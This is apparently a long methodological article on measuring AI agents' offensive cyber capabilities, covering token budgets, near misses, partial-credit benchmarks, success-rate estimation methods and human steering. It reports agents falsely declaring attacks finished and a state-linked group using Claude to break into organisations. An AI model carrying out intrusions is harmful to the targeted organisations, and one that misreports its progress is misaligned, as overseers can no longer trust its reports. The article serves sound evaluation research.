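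A low token limit can still be useful. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The score is a fair measure of what models achieve with 2.5 million tokens, and a lower bound on what they could achieve with more.

*Beyond Success Rate* recommends using one set of runs to get results for several budgets, by checking afterwards which completed runs had succeeded within each smaller budget. Comparisons between budgets are more reliable because they use the same runs, but this method cannot show what would have happened above the largest budget.

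Runs with different limits are harder to combine. Suppose ten runs stop at 10 million tokens and five may continue to 100 million. Six of the 15 succeed within 10 million, including one of the five long runs. Of the four long runs still going, two succeed later, and no agent gives up. Counting 8 successes in 15 runs gives 53%, but this treats the five runs stopped by the lower limit as failures, although some might have succeeded later. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for censored data, multiplies the chances of not succeeding at each stage. Here, 60% of runs don't succeed in the first stage and 50% of the remaining ones don't in the second, so the estimated success rate at 100 million tokens is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. With so few long runs, that estimate is very uncertain.

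Whether a run is limited by money or by time also affects comparisons. A limit in dollars, such as the $3 per run in the study by Milner and colleagues, stops expensive models after fewer tokens than cheap ones. A time limit penalises slow software and servers. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended the time limits on a set of command-line tasks to as much as 32 times their original length. At the original limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with the Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared with more time, which suggests that Codex's advantage was mainly speed.

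## Attempts that came close but did not solve the challenge

A success rate treats all failures alike. A run that never got past the login page counts as 0, and so does a run that took over three of four machines and then got stuck. Measuring partial progress can distinguish these runs, which helps most on hard challenges, where every agent may score zero. But it covers only the steps the agent completed, and people usually want to know about the remaining steps.

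### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is a run that made verified progress towards the goal but did not reach it. Progress is verified if something other than the model's own account confirms it, such as a stolen password that works or a command that ran on the target. Evaluators should decide which milestones count as progress before the run, because otherwise someone reading the log of a failed run can nearly always find something that looks like progress.

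A confident tone doesn't show that an agent came close, because agents such as Erdem's qwen2.5-coder often say an attack is finished when it isn't. Naming the right technique and then dropping it is also weak evidence, because an agent that lists ten techniques will often include the right one.

In one challenge from Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark of attacks on real phones, databases and other systems, the only way into a phone was a text message. A model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. Irregular treats this as a sign of skill in planning an attack, and it may well be. But Irregular reports no effect on the phone, so the run does not count as a near miss.

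The progress also has to be the agent's own. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used what another model had already achieved on the target. If evaluators don't reset the target, an agent can get credit for milestones it didn't reach itself.

### Why runs stop short

| What stopped the run | What the evaluator can try next |
|---|---|
| The budget ran out while the agent was still making progress | Continue from the same point with a larger budget |
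| One step was too hard | Give the agent many tries at that step alone |
| The agent had a working approach and abandoned it | Run it again, or change the scaffold |
| The agent botched the last step, for example by submitting the wrong string | Repeat the last step |

The recorded reason a run ended can be misleading. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten vulnerable virtual machines with a benchmark called DeepRed. It capped each run at 60 steps, and half of the models averaged more than 50, so many runs must have hit the limit. But the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost, with some repeating failing commands or starting over several times, so more steps would probably have helped little.

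Other agents broke in as an ordinary user and then searched for the flag without attempting the hard step, which was gaining the administrator rights they needed.

Where a run stopped also matters. AISI built its range Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. That failure is weak evidence about how well the model attacks industrial equipment.

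### Why "four of five steps" is ambiguous

Suppose a challenge has five steps that an agent must complete in order. Once the agent reaches a step, its probability of completing it is 0.9 for each of the first two steps and 0.8 for each of the next two. It therefore completes the first four steps in about 52% of its runs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table shows what happens next if the last step is hard (a 0.1 probability of success) or fairly easy (0.8).

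| | Hard last step (0.1) | Easy last step (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that complete at least four steps | 52% | 52% |
| Runs that finish | 5% | 41% |
| Runs that stop after exactly four steps | 47% | 10% |
| Average number of steps completed | 2.9 | 3.3 |

In both cases, a run could complete four of the five steps. Average progress differs by only 7 percentage points (59% and 66% of the five steps), even though the success rate differs eightfold.

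A near miss is evidence that the last step is hard. Near misses happen in 47% of runs if that step is hard and in 10% if it is easy. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, one near miss raises the probability of a hard last step from 50% to 82%.

Evaluators can remove the ambiguity by reporting how many runs reached each step and how many completed it. In ten runs, about five would reach the last step. The chance that all five fail there would be 59% if the step is hard and close to zero if it is easy.

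Reporting only the best run adds to the problem because its result may be rare. An agent that completes four steps in 10% of its runs has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

### How benchmarks verify partial progress

| Benchmark | Unit of progress | How the evaluator establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Subtasks | The agent answers set questions |
| DeepRed | Checkpoints from a published solution | Language models read the log |
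| FrontierCyber | Intermediate states of a real system | Planted markers, other automatic checks and expert review |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | Position in a fixed attack sequence |

Zhang and colleagues added subtasks to Cybench because many of its challenges were too hard for the agents of 2024. An agent's partial score is the fraction of subtasks it solves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's partial score averaged 0.257 across the 40 challenges, although it solved only 7 of them (0.175) outright. Each subtask is a question with an answer that is easy to check objectively, but the agent also learns from the question what to look for, so partial credit in the guided mode measures progress made with hints.

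DeepRed's agents get no such questions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from published solutions. Each checkpoint describes a result, such as a recovered password, rather than the use of a particular tool. One language model summarises the log of a run, and another compares the summary with the checkpoints.

FrontierCyber has no published solutions because Irregular doesn't plant vulnerabilities or prescribe a route. Instead, it plants markers, such as an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed, so if a model that attacks through the browser mentions the app's name, it has probably crossed a boundary that should have stopped it. This method works for any route that passes a marker.

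Irregular also gives credit for weaker signs of progress, such as identifying a promising point of attack. Experts have to judge these signs, with help from a scoring agent that Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades. The company reports partial progress separately from solutions, which only a hidden flag or similar proof can establish.

Irregular assigns each challenge an estimated difficulty in advance. Any one estimate may be wrong, so it judges a model by its results across the whole suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the estimates do need correction. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

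### What DeepRed found

In pilot runs, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so a plain success rate would have given every model zero. In the main test, where each model attempted each machine three times, checkpoints did reveal differences between the models.

| Model | Average share of checkpoints completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% (29% to 44%) |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% (19% to 25%) |
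| Devstral 2512 | 21% (16% to 27%) |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% (19% to 22%) |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% (14% to 25%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% (13% to 18%) |
| Nova-2 Lite | 13% (12% to 16%) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% (10% to 16%) |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% (10% to 13%) |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 5% (3% to 10%) |

(The ranges in brackets presumably run from the lowest to the highest of the three passes.)

GPT-5.1 Codex Max is clearly ahead, but the order of the next four models means little. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that current agents remain limited. This is true of the models they chose, but they excluded any that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Much stronger models existed by the time the paper appeared.

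Average completion ranged from 10% on the hardest machine to 25% on the easiest. The agents did best where they could follow the common pattern of breaking in through a website and then gaining administrator rights, and worst where they had to search widely for something unusual.

The scores depend on the labels, so four people labelled 60 logs to check them, with two people on each log. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The best of twelve pairs of language models reached 0.72 against the human labels. Its agreement may be lower on new logs, because all twelve pairs were compared on the same 60 logs.

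Most of the errors seem to come from the summaries. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.72 with summaries by Gemini 3 Flash but −0.26, worse than chance, with summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast. A weak summary can leave out or distort the technical evidence before it reaches the judge.

### Unequal steps, other routes and informed judges

DeepRed gives one point for each checkpoint, whether the agent identified a service or took control of the machine. Many agents manage the early reconnaissance and fail later, so a score of 35% doesn't mean they have done 35% of the work. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's industrial range has seven steps, so one step counts as 14% of the attack there, compared with 3% on The Last Ones.

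Steps from the same run are not independent trials either, because an agent that fails at step 10 may never attempt step 11. Evaluators should not put 16 steps out of 32 into the binomial formula, since each run gives only one result, which is how far the agent got.

Checkpoints can also give a better attack a lower score. An agent that finds a shortcut to the flag may skip half of them and score lower than one that followed the published solution and failed near the end. A verified solution should therefore always earn full marks. Al-Kaswan and colleagues say that each of their machines has a single solution path and that they saw no exceptions in the logs they read. For targets with several solution paths, they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each path.

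A judge who knows the published solution may be too generous, mistaking a correct plan for a completed step, or too strict, overlooking progress on a path the solution doesn't mention. The summaries include notes on what the agent believes and plans, which DeepRed prompts it to write every five steps. Comparing the judge with human raters would not reveal this bias, because the raters had studied the same solutions. A better check would be to show some judges only the target's responses, without the agent's notes, and see whether the labels change.

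### What the step counts on The Last Ones hide

AISI reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

Mythos Preview reached the end in three of its ten runs, and those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus, so most of the gap between the two models comes from the three complete runs.

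One explanation is that a hard step somewhere in the second half of the range is followed by easier ones, so an agent that got past it would usually finish. The averages can't confirm this, but a list of the step at which each run stopped could.

### Two ways to estimate the success rate of an unsolved task

If every run fails, the upper limit on the success rate may be too high to be useful. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two methods for estimating the rate itself. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests both.

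The milestone method divides the task into steps the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each step, the evaluator starts the agent in a state where the earlier steps are already done and measures how often it completes that step. Multiplying these rates gives the estimated success rate for the whole task. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution to prepare the starting states.

Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the method's assumptions hold and each milestone gets as many samples as there are complete runs, the milestone estimate never has a larger variance than the estimate from complete runs. The size of the improvement depends on how the difficulty is spread across the steps. In the five-step example with the hard last step, 100 tries at each step give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Those 500 tries take about as much work as 129 complete runs, since many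 complete runs end early, and 129 complete runs give a standard error of 2.0 points. If all five steps were equally hard and the overall success rate were the same, the milestone method would have a standard error of 1.0 point.

The other method, expert best-of-N, lets an expert help the agent and lowers the estimated success rate to account for that help. At each step, the model produces N possible responses, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the i-th response multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Choosing the first, third and first responses in three steps gives 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

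In information theory, that factor corresponds to log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. A choice far down the list counts as more bits because the model was unlikely to make it unaided. But even the top choice counts as one bit and halves the estimate, so an agent that needed no help in ten rounds would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

### How the two methods performed

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could sometimes solve, so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. The tasks involved programming, logic and calculation, not hacking, and had between two and eight milestones. The researchers ran each task in full 100 times and tried each milestone 100 times, starting from states the agent had reached in successful tries at the previous milestone.

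The milestone method worked well under its assumptions. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every correct intermediate result in the right order, the real success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on just one task.

When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven the real rate was outside the interval. On three of those seven, chance in the 100 complete runs could explain the difference. Agents had reached the right answer in ways the milestones did not allow for. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method.

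| Task | Real success rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Volume of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Expert best-of-N did far worse. It underestimated the real rate on every task, and its estimates showed hardly any relation to the real rates. The researchers used 16 responses per step and three runs per task. They left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still much too low.

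Converting bits to probabilities differently would not solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that you can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, until it takes as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would have the same score but very different success rates. The bits may still describe how much an expert contributed, but they are not a usable estimate of what the agent would do alone.

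For hacking, the milestone method tends to underestimate what a model can do, which is a dangerous error. Targets often have more than one weakness, so a low estimate may apply only to the route the evaluator had in mind.

Prepared starting states may cause the opposite error. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or deal with their own errors. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85% on two groups of short tasks, but only 27% on long scenarios. Much of this drop could occur even if sequencing made no step harder, since twelve steps with a 90% success rate each give 28% overall. Measuring how much harder sequencing makes the steps would require testing the same steps both from prepared states and within complete runs.

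### What a failure costs the attacker

The success rate for one complete run isn't enough to predict what happens when an attacker keeps trying after a near miss. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the outcome depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure.

In the five-step example with the hard last step, success takes an average of about 75 tries at individual steps if the attacker must start again from step one after every failure, and about 15 if the attacker only has to repeat the failed step. With the easy last step, the averages are 9 and 6. Near misses are therefore most worrying when the last step is hard but the agent can keep its progress and try again. A stolen password usually still works after a failed attempt, while a crashed service or an alerted defender may force the attacker to start over.

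Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to a result from Phuong and colleagues. Two Gemini models had failed all ten unguided tries at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues used these 40 failures to calculate an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for the success rate of a complete run.

The reanalysis uses the same 40 failures to calculate how many tries at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 tries if every failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

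This is a recalculation, not another test of the milestone method. It assumes that the agent never does better in practice than it did from the prepared states, can't skip a milestone or take another route, and doesn't improve from one try to the next. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt at least the assumption about other routes.

### Does "nearly solved" mean "soon solved"?

A verified near miss shows that the agent can complete part of the challenge. That part can matter in itself, since an intruder who steals passwords has done damage even without taking over the whole network. But the agent's chance of solving the whole challenge could still be zero, because it may be unable to complete the last step.

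The quickest way to find out whether the last step is easy or hard is to restart from the point the agent reached. In the five-step example, an evaluator can save the state of the target and the agent's memory after step four, then start ten runs from there. The chance that at least five of the ten succeed is 99% if the last step is easy and 0.2% if it is hard. The evaluator would need about 19 complete runs to get ten tries at the last step. DeepRed already restores its attacking machine from a saved clean state between runs, so saving states during an attack should be technically manageable.

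Evaluators should restart from several near misses, because one saved state may be unusually good or bad. They can also start some runs with the agent's memory of the attack and others with only a neutral description of the current state. If the agent finishes only without its old memory, it was held back by its earlier mistakes rather than the difficulty of the step. To estimate the success rate from the beginning, evaluators must multiply the restart success rate by the share of complete runs that reach the saved state. If 3 of 10 restarts succeed and 52% of complete runs get that far, the estimate is 16%.

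Readers can't use restarts to predict what the next model will do. The Last Ones fits the idea that partial progress comes before success, since Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average before Mythos Preview completed them all. Cooling Tower fits it less well. AISI reported complete runs by a newer version of Mythos Preview only a month after the earlier one got stuck, so a model's successor may soon solve a challenge even if the model itself was some way from solving it.

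Two ranges are too few to test the rule, and people tend to remember the near misses that came before a success. A proper test would record which unsolved challenges an older model nearly solved and which it made no progress on, then compare how many of each a newer model solves.

FrontierCyber results could show whether partial progress predicts later success. On the same version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Astra therefore solved at least 52 (27%) of the 192 challenges that Sol had not. If partial progress does predict success, Astra should have solved a clearly higher share of those where Sol had left a marker or built part of an exploit. Irregular's comparison of the two models includes only complete solutions, so it can't be used to check this.

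## What human steering is and how it changes a result

Human steering is information or choices that a person supplies during a run in response to what the agent has done. Someone who has read the agent's output can tailor their help to the exact point where the agent is stuck. A person writing instructions in advance can't do this. The log may still show only a recovered flag, but how much of the success belongs to the agent depends on what the person contributed.

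### From "keep going" to supplying a step

| Form of steering | What the person adds |
|---|---|
| Telling the agent to keep going | The knowledge that the attack isn't finished |
| Restarting a stalled agent | Another attempt |
| Pointing to a promising lead | A choice among ideas the agent already has |
| Correcting an error | A fact that the agent got wrong |
| Supplying a step | Part of the solution |

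Even a person who only says "keep going" is telling the model that the attack isn't finished. Erdem's qwen2.5-coder declared the attack finished too early in 52 of its 100 runs, so answering "keep going" every time could have raised its successes from 25 to as many as 77.

If a person restarts an agent from scratch and tells it nothing new, the restart is another run. If the log records both attempts as a single steered run, readers can't tell that there was a second one. The restart helps the agent more if the target keeps its state, because the agent then loses its mistaken ideas but not its progress.

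How much a lead helps depends on how many other ideas the agent would have tried. Suppose an agent has ten ideas, only one works, and its budget covers five. If it succeeds 80% of the time once it tries the right idea, it solves the challenge in 40% of its runs. A person who points it to the right idea doubles that to 80%. If the agent had only two ideas, the same advice would add nothing, because the budget would cover both.

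To correct an agent's error, a person has to understand the target better than the agent does. In an example from *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), the operator tells the agent that it misused a tool, doesn't have administrator rights yet and should fix the mistake. The agent had been wrong about how far its attack had got, and without the message it might have gone on to look for a flag it couldn't read.

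If a person supplies the step itself, such as the name of the vulnerability or a working command, success on that step shows only that the agent can follow instructions. A person can also steer the agent without writing anything, by choosing among the actions it proposes.

The order in the table is only approximate. Telling an agent to keep going may decide the outcome if it would otherwise stop one command too early, while correcting a small error may change nothing. Steering can also make the result worse if the person is wrong about the target.

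### Help that is not steering

A fixed hint is help that the evaluator writes before the run and gives to every agent in that condition. The guiding questions in Cybench are fixed hints, and so is much of the material that *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives its agents. The benchmark has 41 known bugs in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each bug, every agent receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and many patches include a test that already triggers some of the faulty behaviour.

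Fixed hints can make a challenge much easier. All nine models in the study reached the patched code on nearly every bug, but Lee and Brumley consider reaching that code mostly an exercise in reading the patch. Still, every model gets the same hints, and another laboratory can use them to repeat the test.

Automatic prompts also respond to the agent's behaviour, but they count as part of the scaffold because no person makes a decision during the run.

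An operator chooses which runs to report after they have ended, so the choice can't change what the agent did. But if the operator publishes a success and omits the failed runs, readers will overestimate the agent, even though nobody helped it.

### Two hard cases

Erdem's scaffold checked the agent's last three responses. If they all began with the same 200 characters, it sent a message telling the agent to stop repeating itself and advance to the next phase of the attack. It also sent "move to the next phase" if the agent had labelled all three with the same phase, except during reconnaissance and after a break-in.

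These messages are not steering, because Erdem set the rules before the runs and no person intervened. But when an agent was stuck, the scaffold used them to repeat a fixed hint from its instructions. The instructions had a phase for each of the three vulnerable services, so "move to the next phase" could direct the agent to the next weakness.

A simple check is whether a message would make sense on a different target, as "Stop repeating yourself" would but "now attack the file server" would not. Erdem's success rates are for models that had both kinds of help, and he writes that the automatic prompts pushed runs towards completing the attack by design. Those prompts may also have interrupted some agents that needed more than three rounds for a difficult phase.

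The other hard case is an operator who reads each failed run and puts the lessons into the next prompt. Nobody intervenes during a run, so each log looks autonomous, but the series as a whole is steered. If the sixth run succeeds, "solved without human intervention" is true of that run but misleading, because its prompt included what the operator learned from the first five.

The operator can fix this by freezing the final prompt and starting a new set of runs. If the prompt contains advice about this target, the new runs measure success with a fixed hint. If the advice is general, the prompt is part of the scaffold, and the operator should test it on challenges that weren't used to write it. When the model rewrites its own prompt, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the series is autonomous because no person adds anything.

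Developers revise most scaffolds in similar ways. Lee and Brumley added automatic prompts to theirs after some models stopped too soon in early experiments. Their main runs don't count as steered, because the same rules applied to every model and bug.

### AutoPenBench: from 7 to 21 solved tasks

AutoPenBench has 33 tasks, of which 22 are simple exercises and 11 are based on real vulnerabilities. Gioacchini and colleagues compared an autonomous agent with one that a person assisted, both using GPT-4o. The person gave the assisted agent one subtask at a time. The agent worked on it alone and wrote a report, which the person read before choosing the next subtask.

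| Tasks | Solved by the autonomous agent | Solved with human help |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (5) | 1 | 4 |
| Web security (7) | 2 | 4 |
| Network security (6) | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography (4) | 0 | 1 |
| Real vulnerabilities (11) | 1 | 8 |
| All (33) | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two equally good agents would show a gap this large only about 1% of the time, even under the least favourable assumption, that the assisted agent failed all seven tasks the autonomous agent solved.

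Half of the gain came from the 11 tasks with real vulnerabilities. The autonomous agent found the target in all of them but often failed to identify the vulnerable application, because it relied on a scanning tool's output instead of examining the target more closely. It detected about half of the vulnerabilities, while the assisted agent detected all of them. Human help made less difference where the agent lacked the necessary skill. The assisted agent failed three of the four cryptography tasks, and in one database attack it kept trying a technique that didn't fit the target.

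However, the two agents differed in more than the human help. The scaffold also cleared the assisted agent's memory after each subtask and kept only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues say that removing uninformative text probably helped the model, so the 43-point gain combines the effects of a person's decisions, smaller subtasks and memory clearing. Testing a third agent with a fixed list of subtasks and the same memory clearing would have shown how much the person's responses added.

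The absolute numbers are out of date because GPT-4o is far behind current models. They also don't measure how much the agent helped its operator, because nobody recorded how many of the 33 tasks the same person would have solved without it.

### ExploitBench: automatic prompts that became "human hints"

ExploitBench scores each run by 16 software-checked milestones, from running the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 "with occasional human hints or 'nudges'", and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. The Decoder also describes the nudges as human hints.

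No person gave these hints. Lee and Brumley's software sent a message in three situations:

- The agent had gone 50 rounds without submitting anything for grading. The message asked it to submit whatever it had.
- The agent had used 75% of its 300 rounds. The message gave the number of rounds left and asked it to concentrate on the best result still within reach.
- The agent stopped early. The message asked it to continue.

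*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, also says that the test software added the prompts. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) describes them as reminders with no human in the loop.

Lee and Brumley tested every model with and without the prompts, with three runs per bug in each condition. A model gets credit for reaching a milestone on a bug if any of the three runs reaches it. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model produced at least one building block for an exploit inside V8's protected memory, and the number on which it ran its own code. It leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7, which did neither.

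| Model | Building block, no prompts | Building block, with prompts | Own code, no prompts | Own code, with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The prompts seem to have helped GPT-5.5 and made little difference to most of the other models. GPT-5.5 may have improved partly because it submitted more of its work, since a model gets credit only for work it submits and one of the prompts asks it to do so. The number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 produced a building block rose from 13 to 22, but the number on which it got beyond the protected memory fell from 2 to 1. Submitting partial work that it would otherwise have left out could explain this pattern, but so could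 real progress at the lower level.

Server failures during Gemini's runs roughly tripled in the condition with prompts and ended many runs early. Some of Gemini's drop from 16 to 8 therefore comes from runs that should count as invalid, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the prompts confused it.

The fall from 18 to 16 for Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues report that the model ran its own code on 21 different bugs across the two conditions. If the counts refer to the same runs, it succeeded on 13 bugs in both conditions, on 5 only without prompts and on 3 only with them. If the prompts had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would happen 73% of the time. The prompts did raise the average cost of a run, from $204 to $299.

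### Did Mythos and GPT-5.5 have the same help?

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were not tested under the same conditions, at least for the number of bugs on which each model ran its own code. Press reports give 21 for Mythos and 2 for GPT-5.5. The 21 combines runs with and without automatic prompts, so Mythos had six attempts per bug, all in ExploitBench's own scaffold. Cheng and colleagues report that the only other model to run its own code did so in a proprietary scaffold. Lee and Brumley identify that scaffold as OpenAI's Codex, but they report one such success for GPT-5.5 instead of two.

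The average scores are harder to link to a level of human help. The Decoder reports 9.55 for Mythos Preview in "fully autonomous mode" and 4.30 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but doesn't say what help GPT-5.5 had when it scored 5.51. Mythos had a clear lead either way, since its score without prompts is well above both of GPT-5.5's scores.

Lee and Brumley's own results for one scaffold give the fairest comparison, with equal budgets and three runs per bug. Mythos ran its own code on 18 bugs without prompts and 16 with them, while GPT-5.5 did so on none in either case. The gap between the models is much larger than any effect of the prompts. The widely quoted comparison ranked the models correctly, but readers would be wrong to conclude from it that Mythos needed a person's help.

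OpenAI has since reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, but it isn't directly comparable with 9.90 out of 16, or 62%. Epoch AI says the public leaderboard averages the share of milestones over separate runs, while Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra's 100% combines the milestones from five attempts per bug. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports a concern about contamination, meaning that the model may have learned about these old bugs in training, so the company built a new set of 20 V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra ran its own code on these bugs far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

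The original 41 bugs are now of little use for studying how help affects Astra's score, because neither a prompt nor a person can raise the score of a model that reaches every milestone without help.

### When people's prompting was the bottleneck

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what people do when they steer. It studied 41 of the 95 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour on-campus hacking competition with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. Participants in the study could use a chat assistant based on three Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 people.

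Before the competition, 80% of the participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, people usually ran it and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after looking at them. A person took part in every step, but many added hardly anything, so "human in the loop" poorly describes how much they steered the AI.

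Others added a great deal, such as one high-scoring team that told the assistant a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which gave it a lead to pursue. People with more experience of using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little experience. Those with less experience also ran into more AI errors, including 91% of all cases in which the model's safety restrictions blocked a request. Some of them repeatedly pasted the same challenge into the same conversation, which worked only 13% of the time.

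Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Participants rated their own experience, and people who have solved many challenges with AI may also be better at solving challenges in general.

The researchers also ran 12 autonomous configurations on the same challenges, pairing each of four scaffolds with three models. The best scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, with about $95 in model fees. That score would have placed second among the human teams, and two other configurations would have placed third and fifth.

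Judging the agents by the best of 12 configurations makes them look too strong, because nobody knew beforehand which configuration would win. The winning configuration's scaffold scored only 1,100 points with the weakest model. Across the four scaffolds, agents solved an average of 49% of the challenges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35% with Claude Opus 4.1 and 15% with Claude Haiku 3.5.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of steering. The autonomous agents had up to three attempts per challenge, with a higher spending limit each time, and the best scaffolds could install tools and run commands directly. The chat assistant's developers had not designed it to solve challenges automatically. The human teams might have scored more if they had started one of the better agents and left it alone, but the study didn't test that.

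The study also had no group that worked without AI. One participant with no previous experience solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things, and said afterwards that they couldn't have solved them without it. That may well be true, but it is the participant's own estimate.

### NeuroGrid: a human-only group without random assignment

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, did include people without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams, all of which attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one.

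With this many teams, chance can't explain the 27-point gap (95% interval roughly 18 to 36). But the teams chose their own group, and those that connected an AI agent to the platform may have been more committed than those that signed up to have a look. Suppose that 80% of committed teams and 20% of casual teams solve at least one challenge, with or without AI. If 88% of the AI-assisted teams and 43% of the human-only teams were committed, then 73% of the AI-assisted teams and 46% of the human-only teams would solve at least one, even though the AI had no effect. The effect is probably not zero, but the competition can't show how large it is.

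Help Net Security also reports that AI-assisted teams had a smaller advantage among stronger teams. They solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. AI may help beginners most, but the same pattern would appear if commitment mattered most among weaker teams. The top 5% is also a small sample, only six of 120 teams.

The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team. This is weak evidence that human-only teams are better, because there were eight times as many of them. If the two groups had been equally good, the overall winner would have come from the human-only group 89% of the time.

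It is unclear how much the people in the AI-assisted teams contributed. Help Net Security writes that the agents worked with human oversight, while Tang and colleagues call the event an AI-only competition. Different articles could therefore cite the same teams as evidence about autonomous agents or about people working with AI.

### The case for autonomous runs and the case for steered runs

Evaluators who prefer autonomous runs argue that such runs can be repeated and that the result is due to the AI system alone. Anyone with the same model, scaffold and target can do another hundred runs. A steered run is much harder to repeat, because an operator who has seen a challenge knows something about its solution, even if the evaluator resets the agent and the target. Estimating a success rate for steered runs therefore requires many operators.

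Lee and Brumley exclude even automatic prompts from their main score because some models follow them and others ignore them. A score that included them would reflect a model's willingness to follow instructions as well as its ability to develop exploits.

The argument for steered runs is that real attackers step in when an agent gets stuck. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. A test run without such human decisions could underestimate what a group like this can achieve.

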